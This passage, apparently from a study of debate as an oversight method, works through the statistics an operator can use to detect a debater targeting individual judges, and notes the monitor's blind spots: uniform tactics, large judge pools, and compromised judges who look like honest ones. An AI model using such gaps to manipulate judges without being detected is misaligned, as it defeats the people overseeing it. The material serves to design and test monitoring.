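Looking at each judge separately is the quickest way to detect targeting. If A's argument moves the centre judge from 0.50 to 0.80, her votes in 36 debates before the change and 36 after it give an 80% chance of detecting the shift. The operator usually won't know which judge to watch, and testing all nine requires a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, which raises the number to about 60 debates in each period. That is still far fewer than the 233 needed to detect the change in the total vote. For a ten-point change in one judge, the stricter threshold raises the number from 390 debates in each period to about 650.

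This works only if the same people judge many debates. If each panel comes from a large pool, the operator has to group judges by camp or leaning, and a change in one person's votes may not show in the group's average. Carro and colleagues faced a related problem with judges who had talked to one another, so they tested whole discussion groups instead of treating each person as independent. An operator should likewise treat the votes on one transcript as a group.

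Win rates by judge also don't reveal tactics that work equally well on everyone, and they can't easily distinguish a false judge from a committed one. An honest judge with a 0.90 chance of supporting A votes for it ten times in a row 35% of the time. The chance of such an unbroken run falls below 5% only at 29 votes, and even then the judge may be honest and have become more convinced.
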